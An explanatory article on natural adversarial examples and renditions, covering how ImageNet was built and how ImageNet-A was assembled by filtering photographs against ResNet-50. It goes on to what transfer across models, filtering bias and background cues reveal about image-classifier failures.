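# Natural adversarial examples and renditions: unmodified images that fool image classifiers

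## How image classifiers are trained and tested, and what a natural failure is

A natural adversarial example is an unaltered image that people recognise easily, chosen because an image classifier mislabels it. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) used the name for photographs of dragonflies, alligators and other familiar things that they had collected for this reason. A rendition is a depiction of an object other than an ordinary photograph, such as a sketch, painting, cartoon, toy or sculpture. Renditions are also unaltered and easy for people to recognise, but classifiers trained on photographs have long tended to mislabel them.

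An image classifier is a program that gives a picture one name from a fixed list. Whether a wrong name is interesting depends on where the list came from, how the program chooses, and what the usual test measures.

### ImageNet-1K

Most classifiers in this literature take their list of classes from ImageNet-1K. Its parent database, ImageNet, holds over 14 million web images under almost 22,000 headings from WordNet, a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms and arranges the sets in a hierarchy. The organisers of an annual image recognition contest chose 1,000 of those headings for the ImageNet-1K benchmark and have not changed the list since 2012. "Trained on ImageNet" usually means trained on this benchmark (*Patterns, predictions, and actions*, 2021). *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) gives the size of ImageNet-1K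 as 1,281,167 training photographs, with 732 to 1,300 per class, plus 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for testing. The organisers kept the test labels secret, so most papers report scores on the validation set. No class is a subcategory of another, but many are closely related, including 120 breeds of dog.

The ImageNet team used several search engines to find images for the WordNet synonyms, in English and other languages including Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then compared batches of the images with a definition and clicked on the ones that contained the object. The team kept an image only if a convincing majority of voters accepted it. Deng explains in his doctoral thesis, *Large Scale Visual Recognition* (2012), that the required number of votes varied by class because people agree much more quickly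 about "cat" than about "Burmese cat".

Workers were told to accept images regardless of clutter or occlusion, but Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues describe the resulting test images as mostly simple, clear close-ups. The voting may partly explain this, because an image that is hard to recognize at a glance is less likely to win a convincing majority.

*Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) stresses that ImageNet's workers only confirmed or rejected a proposed label and never saw alternatives. A photograph of a desk with a laptop and a mug on it can therefore carry the single label "mug", and a model that predicts "laptop" is marked wrong.

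Annotators also had to keep artwork out. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, quote the instruction as "photos only, no painting, no drawings, etc." Some renditions got in anyway. The class "triceratops", for instance, contains many because there are no live ones to photograph. For most classes, though, a model trained only on ImageNet-1K learns from photos of the real object and hardly ever from renditions in ink, wool or plastic.

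### From scores to an answer

For each image a classifier computes one number per class, its score. Write the scores as $z_1, \dots, z_K$, with $K = 1000$ for ImageNet-1K. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a model has only three classes and gives a picture scores of 5 for cow, 3 for sheep and 1 for camel. These scores convert to probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. The model outputs "cow", and researchers call the 0.867 its confidence. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's weights to bring the probability of the correct class closer to 1 across all the training photographs.

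Softmax probabilities always add up to one over the listed classes, and the list has no entry for "none of these". Given a photograph of a teapot, the three-animal classifier above still divides all the probability among cow, sheep and camel, and one of them can get 0.99. High confidence therefore means only that one class scored well above the others, and doesn't guarantee a high chance of being right.

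Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images for which the highest-scoring class is the correct one. For a test set $S$ of images $x$ with correct labels $y$, and a classifier $\hat{f}$,

$$\text{top-1 accuracy} = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{(x,y) \in S} \mathbb{I}[\hat{f}(x) = y]$$

where $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. On the ImageNet-1K validation set one percentage point is 500 images. Some papers also report top-5 accuracy, which accepts an answer if the correct class is among the five highest scores. Neither measure distinguishes a silly mistake from a pardonable one: mixing up two near-identical terriers costs as much as calling a Persian cat a candle.

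### The models

Convolutional networks dominated image classification for most of the 2010s. A convolution slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image and records how strongly the pixels at each position match it. Filters in the early layers tend to respond to edges and patches of colour, and later layers combine those responses into larger patterns. ResNet-50, which researchers at Microsoft published in 2015, has 50 layers and about 25.5 million weights. Each block of layers adds a learned correction $F(x)$ to its input $x$ instead of replacing it, and this made very deep networks trainable. At the end, the network averages its responses over all positions to get 2,048 numbers, which one last layer converts into 1,000 scores. ResNet-50 is now an old model, but it matters here because researchers used it as the reference model when they built several of the tests.

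Vision transformers, which Google researchers introduced in 2020, cut the image into square patches instead of sliding a filter over it. The patches are commonly 16 by 16 pixels, so a picture of 224 by 224 pixels becomes a sequence of 196 patches. The model turns each patch into a vector that also encodes the patch's position. In every layer, it computes for each patch a weighted average over all the patches, with weights based on how well their vectors match. Information from one corner of the image can therefore reach the opposite corner in the first layer, whereas in a convolutional network it has to pass through many layers. Vision transformers generally need more training data than convolutional networks because their architecture has less of a built-in assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together.

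Whatever the architecture, the vector just before the final layer summarizes the image, and researchers call its entries features. A linear probe tests how useful those features are for classification. The researcher freezes the trained model and uses labelled images to train only a simple classifier on its features. This classifier computes the scores as $z = Wh + b$, where $h$ is the feature vector, and only the matrix $W$ and the offsets $b$ change during training. If the probe does well, the features already contained the information needed to separate the classes in an easily usable form. If the researcher instead lets the whole model go on training (fine-tuning), a good score is weaker evidence of what the model had learned beforehand.

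Contrastive image-text models get their supervision from captions. The best known is CLIP, which OpenAI presented in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). One part of CLIP turns an image into a vector, and another turns a text into a vector of the same length. According to the textbook account in *Generative Models* (2026), training takes a batch of $N$ images with their captions and computes the similarity of every image to every caption. The model must then pick the correct caption for each image from the $N$ captions, and the correct image for each caption from the $N$ images. OpenAI compares each batch to a small temporary dataset with 32,768 classes and one example of each. The captioned images come from the web, and web collections generally include drawings and paintings as well as photographs.

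Such a model can classify images without any labelled examples of the classes, which is what "zero-shot" refers to. The researcher writes a short description of each class, usually from a template such as "a photo of a cow", and the model picks the description whose vector lies closest to the image's. Closeness here is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by their lengths. With $f$ for the image part, $g$ for the text part and $t_i$ for the description of class $i$, the rule, as in *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026), is

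$$\hat{y} = \underset{i}{\arg\max}\; \frac{f(x) \cdot g(t_i)}{\|f(x)\|\,\|g(t_i)\|}$$

In an invented example with vectors of two numbers each (real ones have hundreds), the image vector is (3, 4), which has length 5.

| Description | Vector | Length | Dot product with (3, 4) | Cosine similarity | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a photo of a cow | (4, 3) | 5 | 24 | 24 / 25 = 0.96 | 0.814 |
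| a photo of a sheep | (0, 2) | 2 | 8 | 8 / 10 = 0.80 | 0.164 |
| a photo of a camel | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 3 / 5 = 0.60 | 0.022 |

The last column shows the result of dividing each similarity by a constant, the temperature, and applying softmax. CLIP learns its temperature during training, but the table uses 0.1 to keep the numbers readable. The predicted label is "cow".

A zero-shot classifier and a linear probe make nearly the same calculation, a dot product between the image's features and one set of weights per class. The probe learns its weights from labelled images. In a zero-shot classifier, the text part of the model computes them from descriptions of the classes, so changing the classes only requires typing new descriptions. The "none of these" problem remains, because the model must still choose one of the descriptions it is given, even if none fits the image.

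### When the test differs from the training data

People use a test score to predict how well a classifier will do on new pictures, which assumes that those pictures come from the same source as the test pictures. Distribution shift is a systematic difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is tested on. ImageNet-1K itself has a mild shift. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) note in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* that its training images came from several search engines, while its validation images came almost entirely from the photo site Flickr.

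A change in score between two test sets doesn't by itself prove a shift. Recht and colleagues split the difference into three parts. Let $L_S$ be the share of errors on the old test set and $L_{S'}$ the share on the new one, and let $L_D$ and $L_{D'}$ be the error rates that unlimited images from the two sources would give. Then

$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_D) + (L_D - L_{D'}) + (L_{D'} - L_{S'})$$

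The first bracket is over-tuning. Researchers have tried thousands of design choices on the same validation images, so their models may fit those particular images too well. The middle bracket is distribution shift. The last bracket is random sampling error, which with 10,000 test images is about one percentage point either way at 95% confidence. One model's two scores can't separate distribution shift from over-tuning, so studies in this area test dozens of models and look at the pattern across them.

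Shifts hurt most when a model relies on a spurious cue, a feature that accompanies a class in the training data but isn't part of the object. The standard example is cows, which mostly stand on grass in photographs, so a model can do well by detecting grass. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) treats this as the typical case of a shortcut, a rule that works on the benchmark for the wrong reason. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) describes an imagined set of pictures in which 80% of the cows are on green pasture. If the set also has an equal number of camels, none of them on grass, the rule "green means cow, anything else means camel" gets 80% of the cows and all of the camels right, or 90% overall, without using any feature of the animals. On pictures of cows on the sand at Goa's beaches, the same rule labels every cow a camel.

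Something like this happens with real systems. *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (2022) reprints three cow photographs from a 2018 paper by Beery, van Horn and Perona, together with the top five tags that one recognition system produced for each. For a cow on an alpine pasture, the list starts with "cow" and "pasture", both at 0.99. The system scores each tag separately, so the scores don't add up to one. For one of the cows by the sea, the tags are "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore", with no mention of an animal. These photographs illustrate the failure, but three are too few to show how often it happens.

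Researchers don't agree on what makes a cue spurious. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) collects several definitions based on stability, in which a correlation is spurious if it fails to hold in future data or under natural shifts. The same paper points out that every correlation fails in some conceivable setting, which would make every correlation spurious. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) reserves the term for correlated features that lead to errors. The definition above depends only on whether the feature belongs to the object, so pasture is a spurious cue for cows even in a country where every cow stands on grass. A test set from that country would never reveal that a model relies on pasture.

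### Four ways an image can be hard

An image can be an unusual photograph of an object from one of the classes the model was trained to recognize. For example, an alligator may be swimming, or an object may be half hidden or at a strange angle. The correct label is among the model's options, and the image is a photograph, like those it trained on.

It can show a class on the list in another medium, such as a lighthouse in embroidery. The classifier can still give the correct label, but the image's textures and fine detail differ from those in photographs of lighthouses.

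An object may also belong to none of the classes a classifier can choose from. ImageNet-1K has a class for triceratops but none for Tyrannosaurus rex, so any label the classifier gives a picture of a T. rex is wrong, and accuracy is not a sensible measure. The classifier should instead give its answer with low confidence. Recognising that an input belongs to none of the known classes is called out-of-distribution detection.

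Finally, an attacker may have altered the image, typically by adding a norm-bounded perturbation. This is a change computed to cause an error and kept below a fixed size so that people barely notice it.

A model's error on an unaltered image, such as an odd photograph, a rendition or a picture of an unknown object, is a natural failure if people find the image clear and the label is right. If a model answers "laptop" for the desk photograph labelled "mug", the benchmark is at fault, so this doesn't count as a natural failure.

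Five test sets supply most of the evidence on natural failures:

- ImageNet-A varies the circumstances of the photograph, keeping only pictures of known classes that a fixed ResNet-50 misclassified.
- ImageNet-O varies the class, with objects from outside the 1,000.
- ImageNet-R varies the medium, with paintings, toys, tattoos, origami and many other renditions of 200 known classes.
- ImageNet-Sketch also changes the medium, but to a single one, sketches in black and white.
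- ObjectNet varies the background, the rotation of the object and the camera's viewpoint for everyday household things.

Only ImageNet-A and ImageNet-O were built from images that a model got wrong, so strictly speaking only they consist of natural adversarial examples. The other three datasets were assembled without checking whether a classifier would fail on their images. ResNet-50 does badly on ImageNet-A because the images were chosen for its mistakes, so its score there is much less informative than the scores of models that were not used in the selection.

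## How adversarial filtering finds photographs that fool many models

Adversarial filtering builds a test set by discarding every candidate that a fixed model handles correctly. Language researchers were already using versions of it when Hendrycks and colleagues applied it to web photographs in 2019 to create ImageNet-A. Nearly every image classifier of the time got this set of 7,500 pictures wrong, including classifiers that weren't used to select them. The conclusions that can be drawn from this depend on how the pictures were selected.

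### Choosing the photographs

The team first cut ImageNet-1K's list down to 200 classes, chosen so that any mistake among them would be glaring. Classifiers would not, for example, have to tell near-identical terriers apart. The team also avoided rare classes such as "snow leopard", products that had changed since 2012 ("iPod"), vague classes ("spiral") and classes that usually appear as backdrops ("valley"), and they thinned out overlapping groups such as "honeycomb", "bee" and "bee house".

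The images for these classes came from sites including Flickr, the search engine DuckDuckGo and iNaturalist, where people post and identify pictures of wildlife. At this stage, the labels were the tags users had supplied. ImageNet's own test set was too small, because filtering would have left some classes with no images.

The team filtered the images with two ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet-1K. They fine-tuned one on the 200 classes and left the other unchanged, using only its scores for those classes. Each network classified ten crops of every image. The team kept an image only if both networks misclassified all ten crops and gave the correct class a probability of at most 15%.

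Some mistakes, such as confusing Persian cats with lynxes, were far more common than others, so the team made a shortlist in which each confusion appears at most 15 times. Graduate students then picked the final images by hand over several months. They had memorised the classes so that they would notice a second object from the list in a picture. Basart (2021) explains in his doctoral dissertation, *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks*, that he and his co-authors on ImageNet-A wanted each image to show a single, recognisable instance of the target class, and that finding enough such images could mean reviewing over 1,000 for one class.

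The paper gives the counts for dragonflies:

| Stage | Dragonfly images left | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Downloaded from iNaturalist | 81,413 | 100% |
| Missed by both ResNet-50s | 8,925 | 11.0% |
| After the cap of 15 per confusion | 1,452 | 1.8% |
| Picked by hand | 80 | 0.1% |

The shortlist of 1,452 images had a cap of 15 per wrong label, so the networks must have given dragonflies at least 97 different ones. The students stopped at 80 images for lack of time, and the authors estimate that hundreds more would have qualified.

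The finished set, ImageNet-A, differs a lot from ImageNet. Hendrycks and colleagues measured the difference with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of a trained network's features for two image collections. ImageNet's validation and test sets are 0.99 apart, while ImageNet-A is 50.40 away from the validation set. The larger distance reflects both the filtering and the images' different source websites.

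People classify these images much more accurately than the networks do. "Natural Adversarial Examples" estimates that graduate students got about 90% right, but doesn't describe how this figure was obtained. The high figure is also partly a result of how the images were selected. Students had already rejected the images they found unclear, which favours people in roughly the way that the filter disfavours ResNet-50.

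### The first scores, 2019 to 2021

On ordinary ImageNet pictures of the same 200 classes, a typical classifier scored 90% or more. These are some of the top-1 accuracies on ImageNet-A that Hendrycks and colleagues reported for models trained only on ImageNet-1K:

| Model | Top-1 accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|
| AlexNet, a much older convolutional network | 1.77% |
| DenseNet-121, a different convolutional design | 2.16% |
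| ResNet-50, newly trained | 2.17% |
| ResNet-152, the same design with more layers | 6.05% |
| ResNet-50 with CutMix | 7.3% |
| Res2Net-50 (v1b) | 14.59% |
| DeiT-small, a vision transformer | 19.1% |
| ResNet-152 with Res2Net v1b blocks | 22.4% |
| DeiT-base, a larger vision transformer | 28.2% |

The two networks used for filtering score zero by design. The ResNet-50 in the table is a separate network that the team trained from scratch, and it classified about 163 of the 7,500 images correctly. Sampling error alone is about a third of a percentage point either way, so the data hardly distinguish ResNet-50 from AlexNet, although ResNet-50 is far better on ordinary images.

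Data augmentation, which alters training images to add variety, helped only slightly. Style Transfer, which repaints training photographs with the textures of artworks so that a network can't rely on texture, added 0.13 points to ResNet-50's accuracy of 2.17%. AugMix, which blends several altered versions of an image, reached 3.8%. Cutout, which hides part of each image, reached 4.4%, and Mixup, which averages two images and their labels, reached 6.6%. CutMix, which pastes a piece of one image into another, did best at 7.3%. Adversarial training, which is meant to make a model resist small computed perturbations, lowered accuracy to 1.68%.

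Architecture mattered more. Adding Res2Net blocks, which let one block of layers combine patterns of several sizes, raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 2.17% to 14.59%. The DeiT transformers did better still for their size, but they were also trained with heavy augmentation, including Mixup. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that Mixup alone raised a ResNet's accuracy by about 4 points, so the transformer design doesn't explain the whole gain. Pretraining on a dataset ten times the size of ImageNet-1K brought ResNet-50 to 11.41%.

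The team also fine-tuned the ResNet-50 that had scored 2.17% on 80% of ImageNet-A and tested it on the other 20%, where it still scored below 2%. Fine-tuning should have helped if the images shared a simple quirk, such as a photographic style peculiar to the source sites. The result isn't strong evidence against such a quirk, though, because the model was fine-tuned on only about 30 images per class.

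### What transfer measures

Hendrycks and colleagues concluded from these scores that the images transfer, meaning that images chosen because they fool one model also fool models that weren't used to choose them. They take this as a sign that classifiers share weaknesses.

Call the filter model A and some other model B, and draw an image at random from the pool of candidates before filtering. The filter keeps the images that A gets wrong, so B's score on the filtered set is a conditional probability:

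$$\text{score}_B = P(B \text{ right} \mid A \text{ wrong}) = \frac{P(B \text{ right and } A \text{ wrong})}{P(A \text{ wrong})}$$

If A's and B's errors are independent, the numerator equals $P(B \text{ right}) \times P(A \text{ wrong})$, and the score is $P(B \text{ right})$, B's accuracy on the whole pool. Filtering against A would then not lower B's accuracy.

Suppose model A correctly classifies 85% of a pool of 10,000 clear photographs, and the 1,500 it misses become the test set. Model B correctly classifies 80% of the pool. If B's errors were independent of A's, B would also score 80% on the test set, getting 1,200 images right. If B instead scored 2%, it would get only 30 right, so 1,470 of its 2,000 errors in the pool would be on images A missed. The other 530 would be spread over the 8,500 images A got right. B's errors would then depend very strongly on A's, because B would fail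 on 98% of the images A missed and only 6% of those A got right.

Now suppose B gets only 5% of the pool right because everything in it is difficult. If the two models' errors were independent, we would expect B to score 5% on the filtered photographs too, so a score of 2% would not be very surprising. A score of 2% can therefore reflect almost complete overlap between the models' errors or almost none, and we need B's accuracy on the unfiltered pool to know which.

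Hendrycks and colleagues don't report that accuracy. The 90% on ordinary ImageNet pictures is not a substitute, because those pictures come from a different source. A proper control would be a random sample of the same downloads, cleaned up by the same students but never run through a ResNet-50. Dividing B's error rate on ImageNet-A by its error rate on the control would measure the dependence, with 1 meaning none. In the invented example the ratio is 98/20, or 4.9. With 30% accuracy on the pool it would be 98/70, or 1.4. Ideally, the comparison would use images from before the cap on repeated confusions was applied, because the cap makes rarer mistakes a larger share of ImageNet-A.

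The dragonfly counts hint that the models' errors are not independent. The filter removed 89% of the downloaded dragonfly photographs because at least one ResNet-50 got at least one crop right or came close. This overstates ordinary accuracy, since each image had twenty chances to be recognised. But even if a single ResNet-50 given one crop got only half of the dragonflies right, independent errors would give the newly trained ResNet-50 a score near 50% on the photographs that remained. Its score across all 200 classes was 2.17%. Some of the other classes may have been much harder than dragonflies, but independent errors seem very unlikely to explain a gap this wide.

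Dependence between models' errors isn't enough to show a meaningful shared weakness, because models will fail together on a blurry or mislabelled photograph, and so will people. The hand selection for ImageNet-A removes pictures that people also get wrong, so the claim that classifiers share a weakness rests as much on the students' judgement as on the filter.

### A difficulty ladder and the knee in the curve

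Errors can also overlap in a particularly orderly way. Imagine all the photographs on a ladder of difficulty, with each model succeeding up to some rung and failing above it. If $a_A$ and $a_B$ are the two models' accuracies on the pool, a model B that is weaker than A scores zero on the filtered set, and a stronger one scores

$$\text{score}_B = \frac{a_B - a_A}{1 - a_A}$$

If A scores 85% on the pool, a model that scores 80% there gets 0% on the filtered set, and one that scores 88% gets 3/15, or 20%. A three-point gain over A on the pool therefore appears as a 20-point gain on the filtered set.

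Real models follow a similar pattern, though less neatly. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, compared 204 ImageNet models and found a "knee" at ResNet-50's accuracy. Models that do worse than ResNet-50 on ordinary images score near chance on ImageNet-A, while scores rise sharply among models that do better. Much of the climb in the early scores may therefore be small gains magnified by the filtering. With the invented numbers above, a model would need to gain only about four points on the pool to reach DeiT-base's 28.2%.

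The failures of AlexNet and other weak networks on ImageNet-A are also informative, because images selected to fool a strong model don't necessarily fool weaker ones. Hendrycks and colleagues note that in language tasks, BERT's errors did not reliably carry over to the weaker GPT-1.

Researchers use the word "transfer" rather loosely for the unseen models that score highest. Basart says images transfer when an unseen model does not do significantly better on them than the filter model. DenseNet-121 fits that definition. DeiT-base doesn't really, since its accuracy is 28.2% and the filter model's is zero, yet Hendrycks and colleagues also describe the images as transferring to vision transformers. They can fairly say that the transformers remained far below the 90% that classifiers get on ordinary pictures.

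### Is the test just hard by construction?

The argument for adversarial filtering is that ordinary benchmarks overstate a model's ability because they contain many examples it can solve with a spurious cue, such as the grass in photographs of cows. Removing the examples that a model can easily predict should bring its score closer to its real ability.

Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) developed this argument furthest in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*. They studied AFLite, an algorithm introduced in *WinoGrande* (2019), a set of commonsense language puzzles. AFLite takes features from a trained model and fits many simple classifiers, each on a random subset of the data. An example's predictability score is the share of classifiers that label it correctly, counting only classifiers that weren't trained on it. AFLite deletes the most predictable examples and repeats the process.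 It is less strict than the ImageNet-A filter, which keeps only the hardest images.

After filtering, the best model's accuracy on SNLI, a dataset where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, dropped from 92.6% to 62.6%. On ImageNet, EfficientNet-B7, a strong convolutional network of the time, dropped from 84.4% to 63.5%. Part of that drop comes from training on less data, but when Le Bras and colleagues trained the same network on a random subset of equal size, it lost only 5.6 points on the ordinary test.

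Some direct evidence that the filtering algorithm AFLite finds cues comes from a synthetic dataset. Researchers planted a cue in 75% of its points, and AFLite removed most of those points. The evidence from real photographs is weaker. EfficientNet-B7 scored 10.4% on ImageNet-A after training on the 40% of ImageNet that AFLite kept, compared with 8.5% after training on a random 40%. Training on the full dataset gave 20.6%, so using more data helped much more than filtering it.

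A model can also get an example right because the example is easy. If a classifier recognises a cow on grass, the filter can't detect whether it used the grass or the cow, and discards the picture either way. Le Bras and colleagues concede that AFLite may remove easy examples. Human accuracy on SNLI also fell after filtering, from 88.1% to 77.8%, a third as much as the model's. A low score on the remaining examples therefore doesn't show that the model was relying on spurious cues in the ones the filter removed.

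Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, extends this argument to language tests that people write to defeat a model. For any model that makes errors, people can build a test on which it scores zero, and models similar enough to it will also do badly, whatever their ability. He considers absolute scores on such tests meaningless as measures of capability. A careful human annotator who sometimes disagrees with the majority label could score 0% on a test built from those disagreements.

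This seems right about ResNet-50, so nobody should read "2%" as a measure of how well classifiers recognize objects. It has less force against comparisons between models, which Bowman treats as a largely separate question. AlexNet and DeiT-base differ considerably from ResNet-50 in design, but all three were trained on the same photographs, which could make them similar in Bowman's sense. Still, if common training data make very different networks fail on pictures that people find clear, the networks share a weakness.

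### Is it fair to compare models on it?

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested how the choice of filter model affects the results, though on language tasks. They ran AFLite on four datasets, using each of 18 language models in turn as the filter, then evaluated all 18 on every filtered set. Stronger filter models generally produced harder tests for all the models. But the ranking of the models changed with the choice of filter. A model almost always dropped several places, and never rose, when the filter came from the same pretrained model.

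ImageNet-A has this problem in principle. Its two filter networks are both ResNet-50s trained on the same photographs, so the second adds little diversity. DeiT-small gets 19.1% accuracy on ImageNet-A, compared with 14.59% for Res2Net-50, which has a similar number of parameters. The lead could come from the transformer design, the training recipe, or DeiT being less like the filter networks. Someone could find out by filtering the same downloads with DeiT and then testing the ResNets on the result.

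Several results suggest the bias is modest. AlexNet and the other old networks also differ from ResNet-50, but this difference did not help them. In the ImageNet experiment by Le Bras and colleagues, the filter used features from EfficientNet-B7, yet that model still scored highest afterwards, losing 20.9 points while ResNet-50 lost 29.1. Phang and colleagues also suggest that chance may explain part of the change in rankings. On one of their datasets, where most models had scored 80% to 90%, the strongest filter left none above 45%. When all the scores are in a narrow band near chance, a few lucky answers can reorder the models. Scores at the bottom of the ImageNet-A table are similarly close together, so its ranking of old networks is not very reliable, but the gap between 2% and 28% is far too wide to be luck.

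Phang and colleagues found another side effect that worries me-too versions of this method more than ImageNet-A itself.

On two of the datasets, five people labelled each example, and stronger filters kept more of the examples on which those people disagreed. Such examples may be hard, ambiguous or mislabelled, and the filter doesn't distinguish between these cases. This problem would be worst if the method were copied without the hand checking.

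Suppose 1% of 10,000 downloaded images are mislabelled and the filter model misclassifies 10% of the rest. The filter keeps all 100 mislabelled images and 990 others, which raises the share of wrong labels from 1% to about 9%. The students reviewed the images to catch these errors, and their review is the main reason to trust ImageNet-A more than a set filtered only by a model. However, Hendrycks and colleagues publish no figures on how often two students agreed about an image.

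Phang and colleagues suggest filtering with several different models, which would spread the disadvantage among them, but they note that this takes more resources and doesn't resolve disputed labels. They also advise against judging a test's difficulty by the score of the model used to filter it.

### How common are such photographs?

ImageNet-A can't show what share of photographs meet its standard, because its makers searched for failures and stopped when they had enough. The dragonfly counts only put the share between about 0.1% and 11%. At least 80 of the 81,413 downloads met the full standard, and at most 8,925 could have, since only that many passed the two-network filter. The true figure depends on how many of the 8,925 were clear, correctly labelled pictures of a single dragonfly, which nobody counted. It would also change with the source, because people who photograph insects for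 iNaturalist take different pictures from those captured by security cameras or taken on a phone on holiday.

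## Why these photographs are misclassified: background, framing and loose concepts

After viewing tens of thousands of photographs that passed their ResNet-50 filter, Hendrycks and colleagues described several patterns in the mistakes. Sometimes a network seems to have learned a concept too loosely. It labels thin radiating lines as a harvestman (a long-legged relative of spiders), metal as a sundial, bicycles and plain circles as tricycles, and keyboards and calculators as digital clocks.

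Other mistakes seem to come from spurious cues in the background. Networks associate hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds, snow with shovels, leafy branches with capuchin monkeys and dumpsters with garbage trucks.

Predictions can also be unstable. Across frames of one swimming alligator, the predicted label changes between unrelated classes, and models classify other alligator pictures as "cliff", "lynx" or "fox squirrel".

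Hendrycks and colleagues observed these patterns but do not report how many ImageNet-A images fit each one. They also examined only failures. If the network had correctly classified a thousand pictures of snow without a shovel, the filter would have removed them all.

### What heatmaps can and cannot show

A heatmap marks the parts of a picture that raised the score of a chosen class. ResNet-50 reduces a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels to a grid of 7 by 7 positions, each with its own feature vector $A_{ij}$, and averages the 49 vectors before its last layer. The score for class $c$ is therefore an average of 49 local scores, plus an offset:

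$$z_c = w_c \cdot \Big(\frac{1}{49}\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\Big) + b_c = \frac{1}{49}\sum_{i,j} w_c \cdot A_{ij} + b_c$$

Grad-CAM, a common method for drawing heatmaps, uses gradients so that it also works on other network designs. For a network like this one, it amounts to plotting the local scores $w_c \cdot A_{ij}$ with negative scores set to zero.

Suppose a small lynx on a wooden bridge fills 4 of the 49 positions. Each of those 4 has a local score of 20 for "lynx" and 0 for "park bench", and each of the other 45 has 0 for "lynx" and 3 for "park bench". Ignoring the offsets, the average is 80/49, or about 1.6, for "lynx" and 135/49, or about 2.8, for "park bench". The network therefore classifies the image as "park bench", although the highest local scores are for "lynx".

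In *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) drew Grad-CAM heatmaps for 100 random ImageNet-A images, using ResNeXt-50, a relative of ResNet-50. The model classified only 6 of the images correctly. In about 70% of the errors, the heatmap for the predicted label did not overlap the object. The model labelled a lynx on a wooden bridge "park bench" with a probability of 0.728, against 0.0007 for "lynx", and a stingray "volcano" with a probability of 0.878. However, the heatmap for the correct label often did fall on the animal.

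It is easy to read too much into the 70% figure. If a network mistakes a wooden bridge for a bench, the map should highlight the bridge, but that doesn't show whether the network would have recognised the lynx without it. Li and colleagues also judged the overlap by eye, and they report no comparable figure for ordinary photographs.

A heatmap can highlight the background even when the evidence comes from the object, because the features at each position also depend on other parts of the picture. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) tested this on ImageNet-1K, where two models based on vision transformers predicted the object's class in background regions at rates of 89.2% and 90.3%. When the researchers removed the object, the background scores for its class dropped, so the evidence had been coming from the object.

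The same paper suggests that many ImageNet-A errors arise at the averaging step, even though some positions in the grid still contain evidence for the right class. In one experiment, the researchers trained networks from scratch on synthetic pictures that each contained several objects but were labeled with only one. The networks predicted that label about 26% of the time. But ResNet-18 assigned 94% of the positions covering an object to a class that was in the picture, and a small vision transformer did so for 63%.

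### Taking the background away

Testing whether the background causes an error requires changing the background. *ImageNet-Hard* (Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) did this with ordinary ImageNet photographs. When everything outside the object's bounding box (the rectangle drawn around it) was blanked out, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 75.75% to 68.02%. When the box was blanked out instead, accuracy was 6.18%, about 60 times the chance level for 1,000 classes. Some of that accuracy may come from the outline of the blank box, which still shows the object's size and proportions.

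Backgrounds can hold clues to a photograph's label even without the object's outline. *Corner Cases* (2025) reports that models can still pick up these clues after software has erased the object and painted over the hole. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) pastes objects onto randomly chosen backgrounds, and its baseline model often relied on the background. The researchers chose their printed examples to show this, so we can't judge from them how often it happens.

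On ImageNet-A itself, Li and colleagues first tried object detectors, which propose boxes and label the contents of each. They trained the detectors on 110,664 ImageNet photographs that came with boxes. For each test picture, they took the label of the box with the highest confidence score as the answer. Retraining EfficientNet-B7 as a detector would have taken too much compute, so they used it to classify 20 boxes proposed by another detector.

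They then had ten volunteers draw a box around the object in every image. The volunteers' work doubled as a check on the dataset. Li and colleagues dropped 127 of the 7,500 images because they contained objects of several classes or because volunteers couldn't recognise the object even when they knew the label. One "ambulance" picture had no ambulance in it. The remaining 7,373 crops gave these top-1 accuracies:

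| Network | Whole photo, usual input size | Whole photo, 800×600 | Detector | Cropped by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.00% | 3.91% | 10.23% | 25.17% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 5.85% | 7.43% | 22.31% | 34.80% |
| SE-ResNeXt-101 | 14.17% | 15.32% | 22.17% | 38.03% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 38.09% | – | 45.74% | 49.29% |
| EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp | 44.70% | – | 53.95% | 59.63% |

AdvProp is a training method that adds computed adversarial examples to the training set. Larger inputs alone helped a little, detectors helped more, and boxes drawn by volunteers helped most. The volunteers knew which object to look for, so their boxes also contain information that no classifier has.

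ResNet-50's gain is partly an artefact, because its score started at zero by design and could only go up. This is less of a concern for EfficientNet-B7, which was not used in the filtering and still gained 11 points from hand cropping.

Even so, hand cropping closed only a fifth to a third of the gap between each network's accuracy in the table and the 90% that classifiers score on ordinary pictures.

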